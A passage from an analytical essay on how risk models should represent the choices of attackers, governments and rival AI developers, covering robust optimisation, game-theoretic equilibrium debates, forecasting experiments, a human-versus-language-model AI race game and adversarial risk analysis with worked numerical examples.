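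Attackers' skill plays the same role here that regulation played in the earlier distinction between observing racing and forcing it. The example also has a weakness, because the 91% comes from only 11 attacks. Elite attackers may have used type 2 only when it was unusually easy. If so, another thousand such attacks would succeed less often. To find out, the defender would again have to understand how attackers choose their attack type.

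### Two cities and an attacker who does research

Brown and Cox's main example involves two targets, such as port cities, and an attacker that has the resources to attack only one. Both sides agree that an attack on city A has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on city B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended city kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths in either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so it chooses the city where an attack is more likely to succeed.

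On this information the attacker will choose B, and the defender should protect B heavily. Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, but can't learn anything more about A. With probability 60% it learns that B would work and attacks there. With probability 40% it learns that B wouldn't work and tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Without any defences, the expected deaths are

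$$0.6\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.4\times 0.3\times 1{,}000{,}000=720{,}000.$$

If the defender protects B heavily, expected deaths fall to 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000, or 180,000, a saving of 540,000 lives. If the defender protects both cities lightly, they fall to 0.72 × 200,000, or 144,000, a saving of 576,000. Protecting B heavily is therefore the worse option, even though B is still the likelier target.

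The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out:

| What the attacker can learn | Probability of attack on A | Probability of attack on B | Expected deaths if B is heavily protected | Expected deaths if both are lightly protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

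The bottom row assumes that the attacker picks A if both attacks would work, and doesn't attack if neither would. Brown and Cox's summary gives the possible probabilities of an attack on A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but their own list of cases shows that the 1 should be 0.

Research affects the defender's choice only if it can change which target the attacker prefers. Suppose that research would revise the chance that an attack on B succeeds to either 40% or 80%, and the chance for A to either 25% or 35%. B remains the better target whatever the attacker learns, so the defender should still protect B heavily.

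Brown and Cox also claim that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both cities, because that is the only case in which there might be no attack. Their numbers don't support this, because although the probability of an attack falls to 72%, every attack succeeds. Without defences, the expected deaths are 720,000, the same as when the attacker can research only B and more than the 600,000 when it can't learn anything.

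The attacker in this example doesn't react to the defences, because they reduce deaths and not the chance of success. If it wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defences, it would attack A when B was heavily protected, and the expected deaths would be 300,000. Lightly protecting both cities would then be better even if the attacker could learn nothing, with 120,000 expected deaths.

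A defender of expert probabilities could accept all of this and say that the experts should have considered the attacker's research. Experts who did so would put the probability of an attack on A at 40%, and analysts using an ordinary event tree with the right success rates would then recommend protecting both cities. Brown and Cox largely agree. They object to probabilities that leave out what the attacker may learn before acting, not to expert judgment itself. They want analysts to model that information explicitly, for example with a decision tree or a game tree.

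### Choosing for the worst case

A defender often doesn't know what an attacker can find out. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the probabilities consistent with what it does know, which they call an uncertainty set, and chooses the option whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest.

In the two-city example, the set contains the three pairs of attack probabilities in the table, each with its own chance of success. The worst result is 342,000 expected deaths if the defender protects B heavily, 612,000 if it protects A heavily, and 144,000 if it protects both lightly. The robust choice is therefore light protection for both cities, and the defender can make it without deciding which case is most likely.

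Ignoring those likelihoods can increase expected deaths. If the attacker can't learn anything useful, the robust choice of protecting both cities leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B heavily. Suppose the defender has good evidence that this case is 60% likely, and that otherwise the attacker can research only B. Protecting B heavily then gives an average of 108,000 expected deaths, compared with about 130,000 for protecting both cities. The robust choice makes more sense when the defender has little idea how likely each case is, or wants a guarantee.

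That guarantee covers only the cases in the set. An attacker with an option the defender hadn't thought of could still do more damage, so the method replaces the difficult task of judging how probable each choice is with the difficult task of judging which choices are possible.

### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

The National Academies returned to these methods in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which doesn't choose one as the best. DHS analysts were still using event trees for nuclear terrorism, and the report describes probabilistic risk assessment as useful for many parts of the problem, including how terrorists might obtain nuclear material and how reliable the defences are. It also describes identifying the scenarios for a nuclear war and estimating their probabilities as major challenges.

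According to the report, game theory is the standard approach to intelligent adversaries, but it is limited by how much analysts know about those adversaries' knowledge, goals and resources. The report says adversarial risk analysis is likely to work better with a small number of well-understood actors, as in a North Korean nuclear threat against the United States, than with opportunistic terrorists.

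One of its examples is a model by Kucik and Paté-Cornell that combines two influence diagrams, one for the Philippine government and one for an insurgent group on the island of Mindanao. Kucik and Paté-Cornell used information from the US and Philippine armies, simulated both sides' choices over three years, and compared the results with what had happened. Nobody can make the same comparison for a nuclear war. The report says models need validation before use, but also that there are almost no data for calibrating nuclear risks.

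According to the report, narrower questions are easier to answer, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to register a given level of radiation. Analysts can test the detector and put the result in a chance node. Whether smugglers would use that crossing is a separate question, and the answer may change once they know about the detector.

### Terrorists who want harm and developers who don't

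In the committee's models, the attacker tries to maximise whatever the defender tries to minimise. As evidence for this assumption, the National Academies review cites a captured al-Qaeda training manual. The review adds that the assumption is cautious, because the defender will do better than the model predicts if terrorists have some other aim. A government that prepares for the deadliest attack therefore gets an upper limit on the expected deaths, if its list of attacks and its damage estimates are right.

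Unlike terrorists, most AI developers and governments want to avoid a catastrophe they might cause, since they would suffer from it too, but they may accept some risk to get ahead of a rival. Assuming they want the catastrophe can produce bad advice.

In the example of the two labs, assuming that both want a catastrophe gives a correct upper limit on the risk with and without the safety technique, but it ranks the two cases in the wrong order. Labs that wanted a catastrophe would always race, so the risk would be 20% without the technique and 10% with it, and the technique would look like a clear improvement. But the labs in the example want the prize and dislike catastrophe, so the technique causes them to start racing and raises the risk from 2% to 10%.

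A modeller can still choose the policy with the least bad worst case over a set of probabilities, as Brown and Cox recommend, without assuming that anyone is malicious. But the set has to reflect what the labs would plausibly do under each policy. If it includes "both race" and "both are careful" whether or not the technique exists, the worst cases are again 20% and 10%, and the modeller makes the same mistake.

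Shared interests also create options that a government doesn't have against terrorists. In the earlier version where each lab wants to match the other, the risk fell from 15% to 2% when one lab could see the other's choice. A terrorist who could inspect the defender's preparations would use them to find a weak point, unless the defences were strong enough to deter an attack.

People who misuse AI are closer to the terrorists in this dispute. The attackers in SaferAI's cyber models also look for weak targets and adapt to defences. But many of them want money, so a ransomware group may pass up the most damaging attack if the victim couldn't pay.

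## Forecasting an actor's choice or deriving it from equilibrium

Game theorists had much the same argument in 1982. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) held that a rational player needs only a probability for what the others will do, and that equilibrium adds nothing. Harsanyi (1982) replied in a published comment that the player has to derive that probability from the others' rationality. On Kadane and Larkey's view, a modeler can put an expert's forecast that developers will race straight into a chance node, whereas on Harsanyi's view the modeler has to derive the probability of a race from a model of the game the developers are playing.

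### The two arguments

Kadane and Larkey treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything, including someone else's choice. Their argument has four steps:

1. A player in a one-off game doesn't know what the others will do.
2. The player may also be unsure what the others want, know and believe, but all of this matters only as evidence about what they will do.
3. The player can therefore put everything it knows into one set of probabilities for the others' choices.
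4. The rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility given those probabilities, as in any other decision under uncertainty.

None of these steps refers to equilibrium or includes a rule for setting the probabilities. Kadane and Larkey thought it an empirical question whether other players are rational or expect anyone else to be, as Levi (1998) explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. They suggested looking to cognitive psychology for theories of how people decide, according to Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*. Spohn (1982) took a similar view in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. He wrote that other people are part of the outside world to a decision maker, and that they often enter our plans in the same way as traffic or the weather.

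Harsanyi's reply also has four steps:

1. In many games, the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.
2. This is information about what they will do.
3. Solution concepts such as the Nash equilibrium describe mathematically what it means to act rationally among players with these expectations.
4. A player who sets solution concepts aside therefore throws information away.

Harsanyi added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about players who aren't fully rational. Rios and Rios Insua propose a compromise between the two positions in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, but they still call the difficulty of assessing these probabilities the key objection to Kadane and Larkey's approach.

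Harsanyi's second step is right. In the earlier two-lab example, once the safety technique exists, each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Anyone who knows this and thinks the rival is rational has to expect it to race. Kadane and Larkey can accept this, since they can treat a rival's rationality as further evidence about what it will do. They disagree with Harsanyi about whether rational players who expect each other to be rational must end up in equilibrium.

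Spohn examines the usual argument that rational players must play an equilibrium. If a published theory names the one rational choice for every player, each player can look up the choices it names for the others, so the theory holds up only if every choice is a best response to the rest. Holt and Roth make a similar point about advising all the players at once. Spohn objects that there may be no such theory, because a theory of rational choice may only be able to rule out some options, leaving several that a rational player could take.

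### What common knowledge of rationality implies

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which choices they could rule out by assuming common knowledge of rationality. Under this assumption, every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Bernheim and Pearce called the remaining choices rationalizable.

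The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann and Bob have three options each. One of Bob's options is worse for him than another whatever Ann does, so a rational Bob won't take it. One of Ann's options benefits her only if Bob takes that bad option, so she drops it once she knows Bob is rational. No more options can be eliminated this way, which leaves four of the nine outcomes. Each player's choice is a best response to the other's in only two of those four.

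In some games, common knowledge of rationality does not rule anything out. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) uses a game with the payoffs below, which we can apply to two labs. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each lab wants to race alone, but if both race, an accident leaves them with nothing. The game has three Nash equilibria: A races alone, B races alone, or each races with probability 50%.

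Suppose Lab A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will race. A's expected payoff is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from racing and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 from holding back, so A races. The 30% doesn't match any of the three equilibria, but it is consistent with B being rational. B will race if it expects A to hold back, and A may be 30% sure that B expects this. B would have good reason to expect it if B thought that A expected B to race. This chain of expectations can continue forever without either lab making a reasoning error. If B reasons about A in the same way, both labs race and get nothing, even though both are rational and each knows that the other is.

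Harsanyi's information is therefore real, but it isn't always enough to derive an equilibrium. An expert's forecast of 30% isn't wrong merely because it matches no equilibrium.

With three or more actors, it also matters whether a player thinks the others' choices are linked. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Charles can win 3 by guessing Ann's choice, or 2 by betting correctly that Ann's and Bob's choices will match. If he is sure they will match but thinks Ann is equally likely to choose either option, betting on a match has an expected payoff of 2, and guessing Ann's choice has an expected payoff of 1.5. If he thinks they choose independently, betting on a match is never his best option. A model that gives two labs unconnected nodes can therefore make a third actor's sensible choice look irrational.

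### The common prior and correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann proved in 1987 that if players each maximise expected utility whatever they learn, and also share a common prior, the result is a correlated equilibrium. The common prior assumption says that all the players start with the same probabilities for everything that might happen, including every player's choices and beliefs. Any later disagreement between them comes only from having learned different things.

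In a correlated equilibrium, players act as if a mediator had privately told each of them what to do and none could gain by disobeying. In Hédoin's example, the mediator picks "both hold back", "only A races" or "only B races", each with probability one third. If A hears "race", it knows that B will hold back, so it gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. If A hears "hold back", it thinks B is equally likely to race or hold back, so it expects 2.5 either way and gains nothing by disobeying. Aumann's proof doesn't need a mediator, because the players' private information has the same effect.

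Assuming a common prior can narrow a forecast considerably. In a game where labs A and B each choose whether to race or hold back, racing raises a lab's payoff by 1 if its rival holds back and lowers it by 1 if its rival races. A lab will therefore race only if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to hold back as to race. If the labs share a prior, the probability that both race can't exceed the probability that only A races or the probability that only B races, so it can't exceed one third.

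| Assumption | Probability that both labs race |
|---|---|
| Rationality is common knowledge | 0% to 100% |
| Rationality is common knowledge and the labs share a prior | 0% to 33% |
| The labs play a Nash equilibrium | 0% or 25% |

The 33% is a limit on the labs' shared prior. A modeller who has other information, or who doubts that the labs share a prior, can reasonably use a higher figure.

Aumann called equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view of the world. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, disagrees and considers two readings of the common prior. It may be only a convenient way to represent what the players now believe about each other, in which case they never held it and it is unclear what sharing it would mean. Or it may be a belief they really held earlier, but Gul finds this reading distinctly non-Bayesian and sees problems with assuming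 that everyone held the same one. Larrouy and Lecouteux add that a theorist can always construct a suitable prior once the equilibrium is known, but this doesn't help a player choose.

The assumption seems a poor fit for rival AI companies, which have different histories and secrets. For example, it rules out a race between two labs that were each certain the other would hold back.

Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, ask what payoff a player can rationally expect. They treat the players' beliefs as part of the situation, and call those beliefs rational if rationality is common knowledge and the players share a prior. A two-player zero-sum game has only one rational expectation, but other games can have many. To find them for one player, they list each of that player's options twice and look for the correlated equilibria of this larger game. The duplicates allow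 the player to make the same choice on two different sets of information, with different expectations each time.

In the game above, a lab can rationally expect any payoff from 1 to 5. The two labs' expectations may even be impossible to meet together, a possibility Hédoin (2016) points out in *Game Theory, Game Situations and Rational Expectations*. If the mediator chooses "only A races", A expects 5 and B expects 2.5, because B doesn't know what A heard. These expectations can't both be met, because B gets 1 when A gets 5.

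In an earlier paper, *When all is said and done* (2005), Aumann and Dreze warn that even if a game has just one Nash equilibrium, it isn't clear that players should play it or expect its payoff. Like Harsanyi, they still require beliefs to reflect the players' mutual rationality. But their result usually leaves a range of possible forecasts, so a modeller needs some other basis for choosing one.

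### Probabilities for one's own choice

A shared prior covers everyone's choices, so it also gives each lab a probability for its own choice. In the mediator example, lab A starts with a probability of one third that it will race. Hédoin notes that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of decisions, the states a decision maker is uncertain about don't include the decision maker's own choice. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that this choice has to be left out, because people who are still deliberating can't assign probabilities to their own options.

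Levi and Spohn's main argument against decision makers assigning probabilities to their own choices is about betting, a common way to measure how strongly someone believes something. Suppose a minister who is about to decide on a law can pay £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the law goes ahead. If the minister already prefers the law, the ticket is a certain profit of £40. If the minister would rather drop the law and £40 isn't enough to change that, the ticket is worthless. Whether the minister buys the ticket therefore depends on how much the law and the money matter to them, so it doesn't measure a belief about whether the law will go ahead. Levi and Spohn also argued that such a probability would be useless, because a decision maker works out the expected utility of each option on the supposition of taking it, and this calculation doesn't use the probability of taking it.

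Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce both replied to these arguments in 2002. Rabinowicz concluded that deliberating need not prevent people from predicting their own choices. Joyce objected that the betting argument relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. In his view, people can't decide deliberately without forming beliefs about what they are deciding, and such beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. But he agreed that these beliefs don't help justify the choice.

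That point of agreement is enough for a government whose own regulation is a node in the model. The four-node network introduced at the start gives strict regulation a probability of 40% and puts the risk of catastrophe at 7.7%. That is a sensible average for an outside forecaster, but the government needs to compare the 3.9% risk under strict regulation with the 10.2% risk under lax regulation. The 40% does not affect that comparison.

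The 40% may still matter as the developers' forecast of what the government will do. Suppose the developer in the earlier influence diagram must commit before it knows the law. Racing yields −5 under either law, while holding back yields −3 under strict regulation and −7 under lax regulation. The developer will hold back only if it thinks strict regulation is more than 50% likely, so at 40% it races. The government's model then needs a decision node for the law and a separate chance node for what developers expect the law to be. A credible early announcement of strict regulation could lower the risk by raising the probability developers assign to it above 50%.

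A government can also assign probabilities to what its successors will do, because it isn't making those decisions itself. The same goes for a ministry analyst forecasting what ministers will decide.

### Forecasts of real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting people's decisions. Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, an argument between American football players and team owners over revenue, and an investment decision at British Steel. Some participants read a description of a conflict and predicted the decision using their own judgement. Game theorists read the same descriptions and used whatever methods they liked. Other participants role-played the people involved, and the decision they reached became the forecast. A forecast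 was correct if it matched the real decision.

| Method | Participants | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 933 | 158 | 64% |

*Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) gives separate results for the five conflicts in which people with opposing roles interacted. Game theorists were right 28% of the time in these conflicts, and role-players 61%. Armstrong's summary for Knowledge at Wharton gives 27% for unaided judgement, no better than chance. If these averages and those for all six conflicts are correct, game theorists must have been right about 80% of the time in the sixth, roughly as often as role-players. Nearly all of the game theorists' lead over unaided judgement therefore came from that one conflict.

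*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three conflicts of types that game theory experts prefer, because the choice of cases might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. Across eight conflicts, game theorists' forecasts were right 31% of the time, compared with 32% for students using their own judgement and 62% for role-players.

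Merely thinking about the other side's position doesn't seem to improve forecasts much. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to imagine themselves in each party's position and forecast nine conflicts. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for chance and 60% for groups that acted out the roles. Larrouy and Lecouteux propose that players form their beliefs by simulating a rival's reasoning in their own minds. People may well do this, but on this evidence it produces poor forecasts. Larrouy and Lecouteux themselves cite experiments in which people wrongly assume that others think as they do.

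When people act out a conflict, they have to respond to moves they didn't expect. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing generators before a new market opened. The executives behaved so differently from how they thought the market would work that the company ignored the exercise. A manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened.

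These results give little support to either side of the 1982 dispute, since neither unaided judgement nor game theorists' analysis did much better than guessing. The game theorists may have misjudged what the parties wanted, so the results don't show that equilibrium itself predicts badly. The sample is also small, because even a hundred forecasts about eight conflicts test a method on only eight decisions. And the participants forecast decisions in situations that really occurred, not how those decisions would have changed under a different law. A chance node is most likely to mislead on questions about such changes, and the experiments don't show which method answers them best.

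### People and language models in a laboratory race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question by comparing a theoretical model, human players and language models in the same AI race game, taken from an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han.

In each round, two companies choose between Safe, which moves a company forward by 1, and Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and pays more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie. Each winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.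 A losing company faces no setback and keeps what it earned in each round.

A company that always chooses Safe is easy to exploit, even in the 90% version. In a race of average length (nine rounds), a rival that chooses Unsafe only once wins the prize and has a 10% chance of a setback. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × (100 + 8 + 2.4), or about 99, compared with 50 + 9 = 59 if it never chooses Unsafe. A company that copies its rival's last move is harder to exploit, because it usually catches up one round later.

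The theoretical model is evolutionary, which means that strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. It includes four strategies and predicts a sudden change between the 60% and 90% versions:

| Maximum risk | Most common strategy in theory | Predicted share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% |
| 60% | Start with Unsafe, then copy the rival | 98.0% |
| 90% | Start with Safe, then copy the rival | 1.9% |

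Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the versions with 60% and 90% risk, although the theory predicts that Unsafe choices would fall by 96 percentage points. Across all versions, the 340 people in Pham and colleagues' comparison chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. If equal numbers of people played each version, the theory's average would be 66%, only ten points too high, even though its prediction for the effect of raising the risk from 60% to 90% was badly wrong. A decision rule derived from a game model can therefore fail as a guide to policy in the same way as a fixed probability table.

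In the experiment, a rival's previous move best predicted whether a participant would choose Unsafe, and participants who had fallen behind chose it more often. This suggests that an arrow to a developer's behaviour from a rival's behaviour may matter more than one from the level of risk. But a short laboratory game is weak evidence about companies, whose managers have months to think and far more to lose. The experiment also tests only one evolutionary model with four strategies, not equilibrium reasoning in general.

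The language models chose Unsafe at very different rates. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the models also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two patterns, each of which began with both companies choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano, an exception, came closest to the human average, but about half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns.

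A language model may also play a game without correctly calculating its payoffs. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. These findings are a reason for caution when modellers use a language model to stand in for people, as SaferAI did when it prompted Claude to play five cybersecurity experts. Simulated players may differ from each other much less than real ones do, and their average response may depend mainly on which language model the modeller picked.

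## Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis represents another actor's choice as a chance node and calculates the node's probabilities from an uncertain model of that actor's decision problem. The method advises one actor, the client, and treats the others as opponents, even if they aren't hostile.

### Deriving the probability step by step

Rios and Rios Insua start with a client who chooses a defence $d$ while an attacker chooses an attack $a$, neither seeing the other's choice. The outcome $s$ is a successful or a failed attack. The client's best defence is

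$$d^*=\arg\max_d\ \sum_a \pi(a)\sum_s p(s\mid d,a)\,u(d,s).$$

The client can supply its own utilities $u$ and its own probabilities $p$ for the outcome. What it lacks is $\pi(a)$, the probability of each attack. To find it, the client writes down the attacker's problem:

$$A^*=\arg\max_a\ \sum_d \Pi_A(d)\sum_s P_A(s\mid d,a)\,U_A(a,s).$$

The capital letters stand for quantities the client is unsure about, each with a range of possible values. $U_A$ is what the attacker wants, $P_A$ is how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is, and $\Pi_A$ is what the attacker expects the client to do. A computer draws one value for each, finds the best attack for someone with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. If an attack comes out best in 30% of the draws, its probability is 30%. That figure reflects only the client's uncertainty about what the attacker wants and believes, because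 the simulated attacker always chooses the best attack.

$\Pi_A$ is the hardest part to estimate. The client can simulate its own decision as the attacker might see it, but that requires a guess about what the attacker thinks the client expects, and so on indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua add levels of guesses until the client has no information about the next one. At that point the client enters a direct estimate or, if it can't make one, a distribution that favours no value over any other. The client should then check whether changing this last distribution would change the recommendation.

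If the attacker sees the defence before choosing, the client usually doesn't need $\Pi_A$. The client runs the simulation once for each defence to get separate sets of attack probabilities. These form a conditional probability table for an arrow from policy to behaviour, like the one a modeller could ask experts to fill in.

### Air marshals

In Rios and Rios Insua's example, the Department of Homeland Security decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. Terrorists, who don't know whether marshals are aboard, decide whether to try a hijacking. If no hijacking succeeds, the department's utility is 80 with marshals and 100 without. If one does, its utility is 0 or 10. The department thinks an attempt would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without.

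The department considers two classes of attacker. A failed attempt is worth 0 to both.

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the threat comes from this class | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of a successful hijacking | 50 to 100, most likely 100 | 0 to 100, most likely 100 |
| Value of not trying | 0 to 50, most likely 0 | 0 to 100, most likely 0 |
| Attacker's estimate of success with marshals | 0% to 50%, all equally likely | 0% to 50%, most likely 0% |
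| Attacker's estimate of success without marshals | 50% to 100%, all equally likely | 50% to 100%, most likely 100% |
| Attacker's estimate that there are marshals | Simulated | About 75% |
| **Resulting probability of an attempt** | **84%** | **39%** |

The department believes that Class I attackers can analyse its decision, so it simulates that analysis too. It has no idea what these attackers think it expects of them, so it stops there and treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

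After 10,000 draws, the overall probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 75%. The department's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without, so it should use them.

The department's own utilities favour marshals whenever an attempt is more than about 31% likely, and attackers of either class are more likely than that to make one. The extra level of reasoning about Class I therefore improves the forecast here but can't change the decision. Even if Class I attackers were certain that every flight had marshals, they would still try about 60% of the time given the inputs in the table, and the overall probability of an attempt would be about 56%.

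### Comparison with Bayes-Nash equilibrium

Harsanyi's Bayes-Nash equilibrium also allows for uncertainty about an opponent. Each player has a "type", known only to that player, which fixes its utilities and beliefs. In equilibrium, each type of each player chooses a best response to the other players' decision rules. To calculate the equilibrium, the analyst assumes that the players have a common prior over the types and that they all know this. Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic for terrorism, because the two sides would have to reveal their beliefs about each other.

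*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two methods recommend the same choice if the opponent sees the client's move before choosing. The client's distribution over the opponent's utilities and beliefs then serves the same purpose as the prior over types, but the client doesn't have to assume that the opponent shares it. When both sides choose at the same time, the opponent's beliefs about the client matter too, and the recommendations can differ.

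### The proportional rule and an experiment

In 2002, Paté-Cornell and Guikema proposed a simpler way to model terrorists' choices. The analyst makes a single best estimate of the attacker's expected utility from each attack, then sets the probabilities of the attacks in proportion to those utilities. Two attacks worth 60 and 40 to the attacker would have probabilities of 60% and 40%. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the attack worth 60. The probabilities also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 100 to both values does not change the attacker's preferences, but it lowers the first probability from 60% to 53%.

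The rule nevertheless did well in an experiment. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in April 2019 to forecast three decisions over the next 30 days, including whether Theresa May would call an election. Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated the decision maker's chance of success and the lowest chance at which that person would act. About 30% of the direct forecasts conflicted with these later answers. For example, a participant might call an action unlikely but then rate its chance of success high enough for the decision maker to act.

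The researchers used the later answers to calculate new forecasts in four ways. One method assumed that the decision maker would certainly act if the estimated chance was high enough, and it did worse than the direct forecasts. The other three did better, and none had a major advantage over the others. They were adversarial risk analysis, which allows for errors in the estimates; the proportional rule; and multinomial logit, a similar rule from economics.

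Part of the improvement may come from caution. Gomez and colleagues note that adversarial risk analysis moved less knowledgeable participants' forecasts towards 50%, and their version of the logit rule can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. Around half of the calculated forecasts still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The experiment covered only three events, so it supports admitting uncertainty about an actor's reasons more than it supports any particular formula.

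### A regulator and a developer

The developer in the earlier influence diagram gained 6 units from racing, paid a fine of 5 for racing under strict regulation, and lost 100 in a catastrophe. A real regulator wouldn't know these utilities. Suppose it thinks the gain could be anything from 0 to 12 and the loss is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. The averages are still 6 and 100, and the developer still sees the law before choosing.

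Under lax regulation, racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 7% to 11%, so the developer races if its gain is more than 0.04 times its loss. Under strict regulation, racing raises the probability from 3% to 6% and also incurs the fine, so the gain has to be more than 5 plus 0.03 times the loss. In one draw, the gain might be 7 and the loss 150. This developer would race under lax regulation, because 7 is more than 6, but not under strict regulation, because 7 is less than 9.5. Repeating this over all possible values gives the probabilities below.

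| Policy | Probability of racing | Probability of catastrophe | Government's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 67% | 9.7% | −9.7 |
| Strict, fine of 5 | 33% | 4.0% | −10.0 |
| Strict, fine of 8 | 10% | 3.3% | −9.3 |
| Strict, fine of 10 | 1% | 3.0% | −9.0 |

When the regulator knew the developer's utilities, strict regulation with a fine of 5 was clearly better than lax regulation (−9 against −11). When the regulator is uncertain about them, strict regulation is slightly worse, because there is a one in three chance the developer will race anyway. A larger fine makes strict regulation the better choice again, if it costs the government nothing extra to impose. The regulator can assess each new fine by rerunning the simulation, without consulting experts again.

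In the simulation, a safety technique that halves every risk of catastrophe also raises the probability of racing under lax regulation from 67% to 83%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 9.7% to 5.2%, but would fall to 4.8% if the developer's behaviour stayed the same. The developer's response is more gradual than in the two-lab example. Each possible developer still has a sharp threshold for racing, but the regulator doesn't know where it is and averages over the possibilities.

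The nested question arises in the earlier variant where the developer must commit before it knows the law. Its choice depends on $q$, the probability it gives to strict regulation with a fine of 5. With these numbers, the regulator's probability that the developer races is 67% minus one third of $q$. If the regulator treats all values of $q$ as equally likely and reasons no further, that probability is 50%. More reasoning about the developer's expectations could move it anywhere between 33% and 67%.

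Yet lax regulation is the regulator's better choice throughout that range, whatever the developer expects. The government loses 6 units by passing a strict law too late to influence the developer, and the law lowers the risk of catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points, worth 5 units. But a developer who can work this out will expect lax regulation and race with probability 67%. An early public commitment to strict regulation could again help, though here the fine would have to be larger, such as 8 or 10.

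### Uses in cybersecurity and AI

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira et al., 2021) adapted the method to companies choosing security measures and insurance. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira et al., 2024) extended that framework to systems that contain AI, using automated driving as an example.

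A more recent master's thesis from Aalto University, *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* (Rajala, 2026), applies the method to a water utility whose attackers flood its control systems with internet traffic, and to a nursing home facing ransomware. The water utility's simulated attacker sees the utility's level of protection but not its insurance. It launches up to 30 attacks, and fewer when protection is stronger.

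For the nursing home, Rajala compared 36 combinations of security measures and insurance. The best one included multi-factor authentication, backups that attackers can't alter, basic detection software and insurance. Its expected utility was 0.9969, compared with 0.9962 for the next best. Rajala warns that random variation in the simulation can change the order of options this close together, so there is little reason to recommend the first over the second. The model can still rule out poor options, since the worst combination scored 0.81.

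*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies adversarial risk analysis to a convoy choosing a route through a city during an insurgency. In simulated journeys, the convoy gained an advantage by using the method with a prior over types of opponent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes a related approach to cyberattacks that use AI agents. It models an adversary instead of accidents and derives the set of possibilities to guard against from the cost of attacking.

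These applications are about attackers. Even for attackers, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI evaluation frameworks have only begun to include reasoning about adversaries, and not yet systematically.

### Objections and replies

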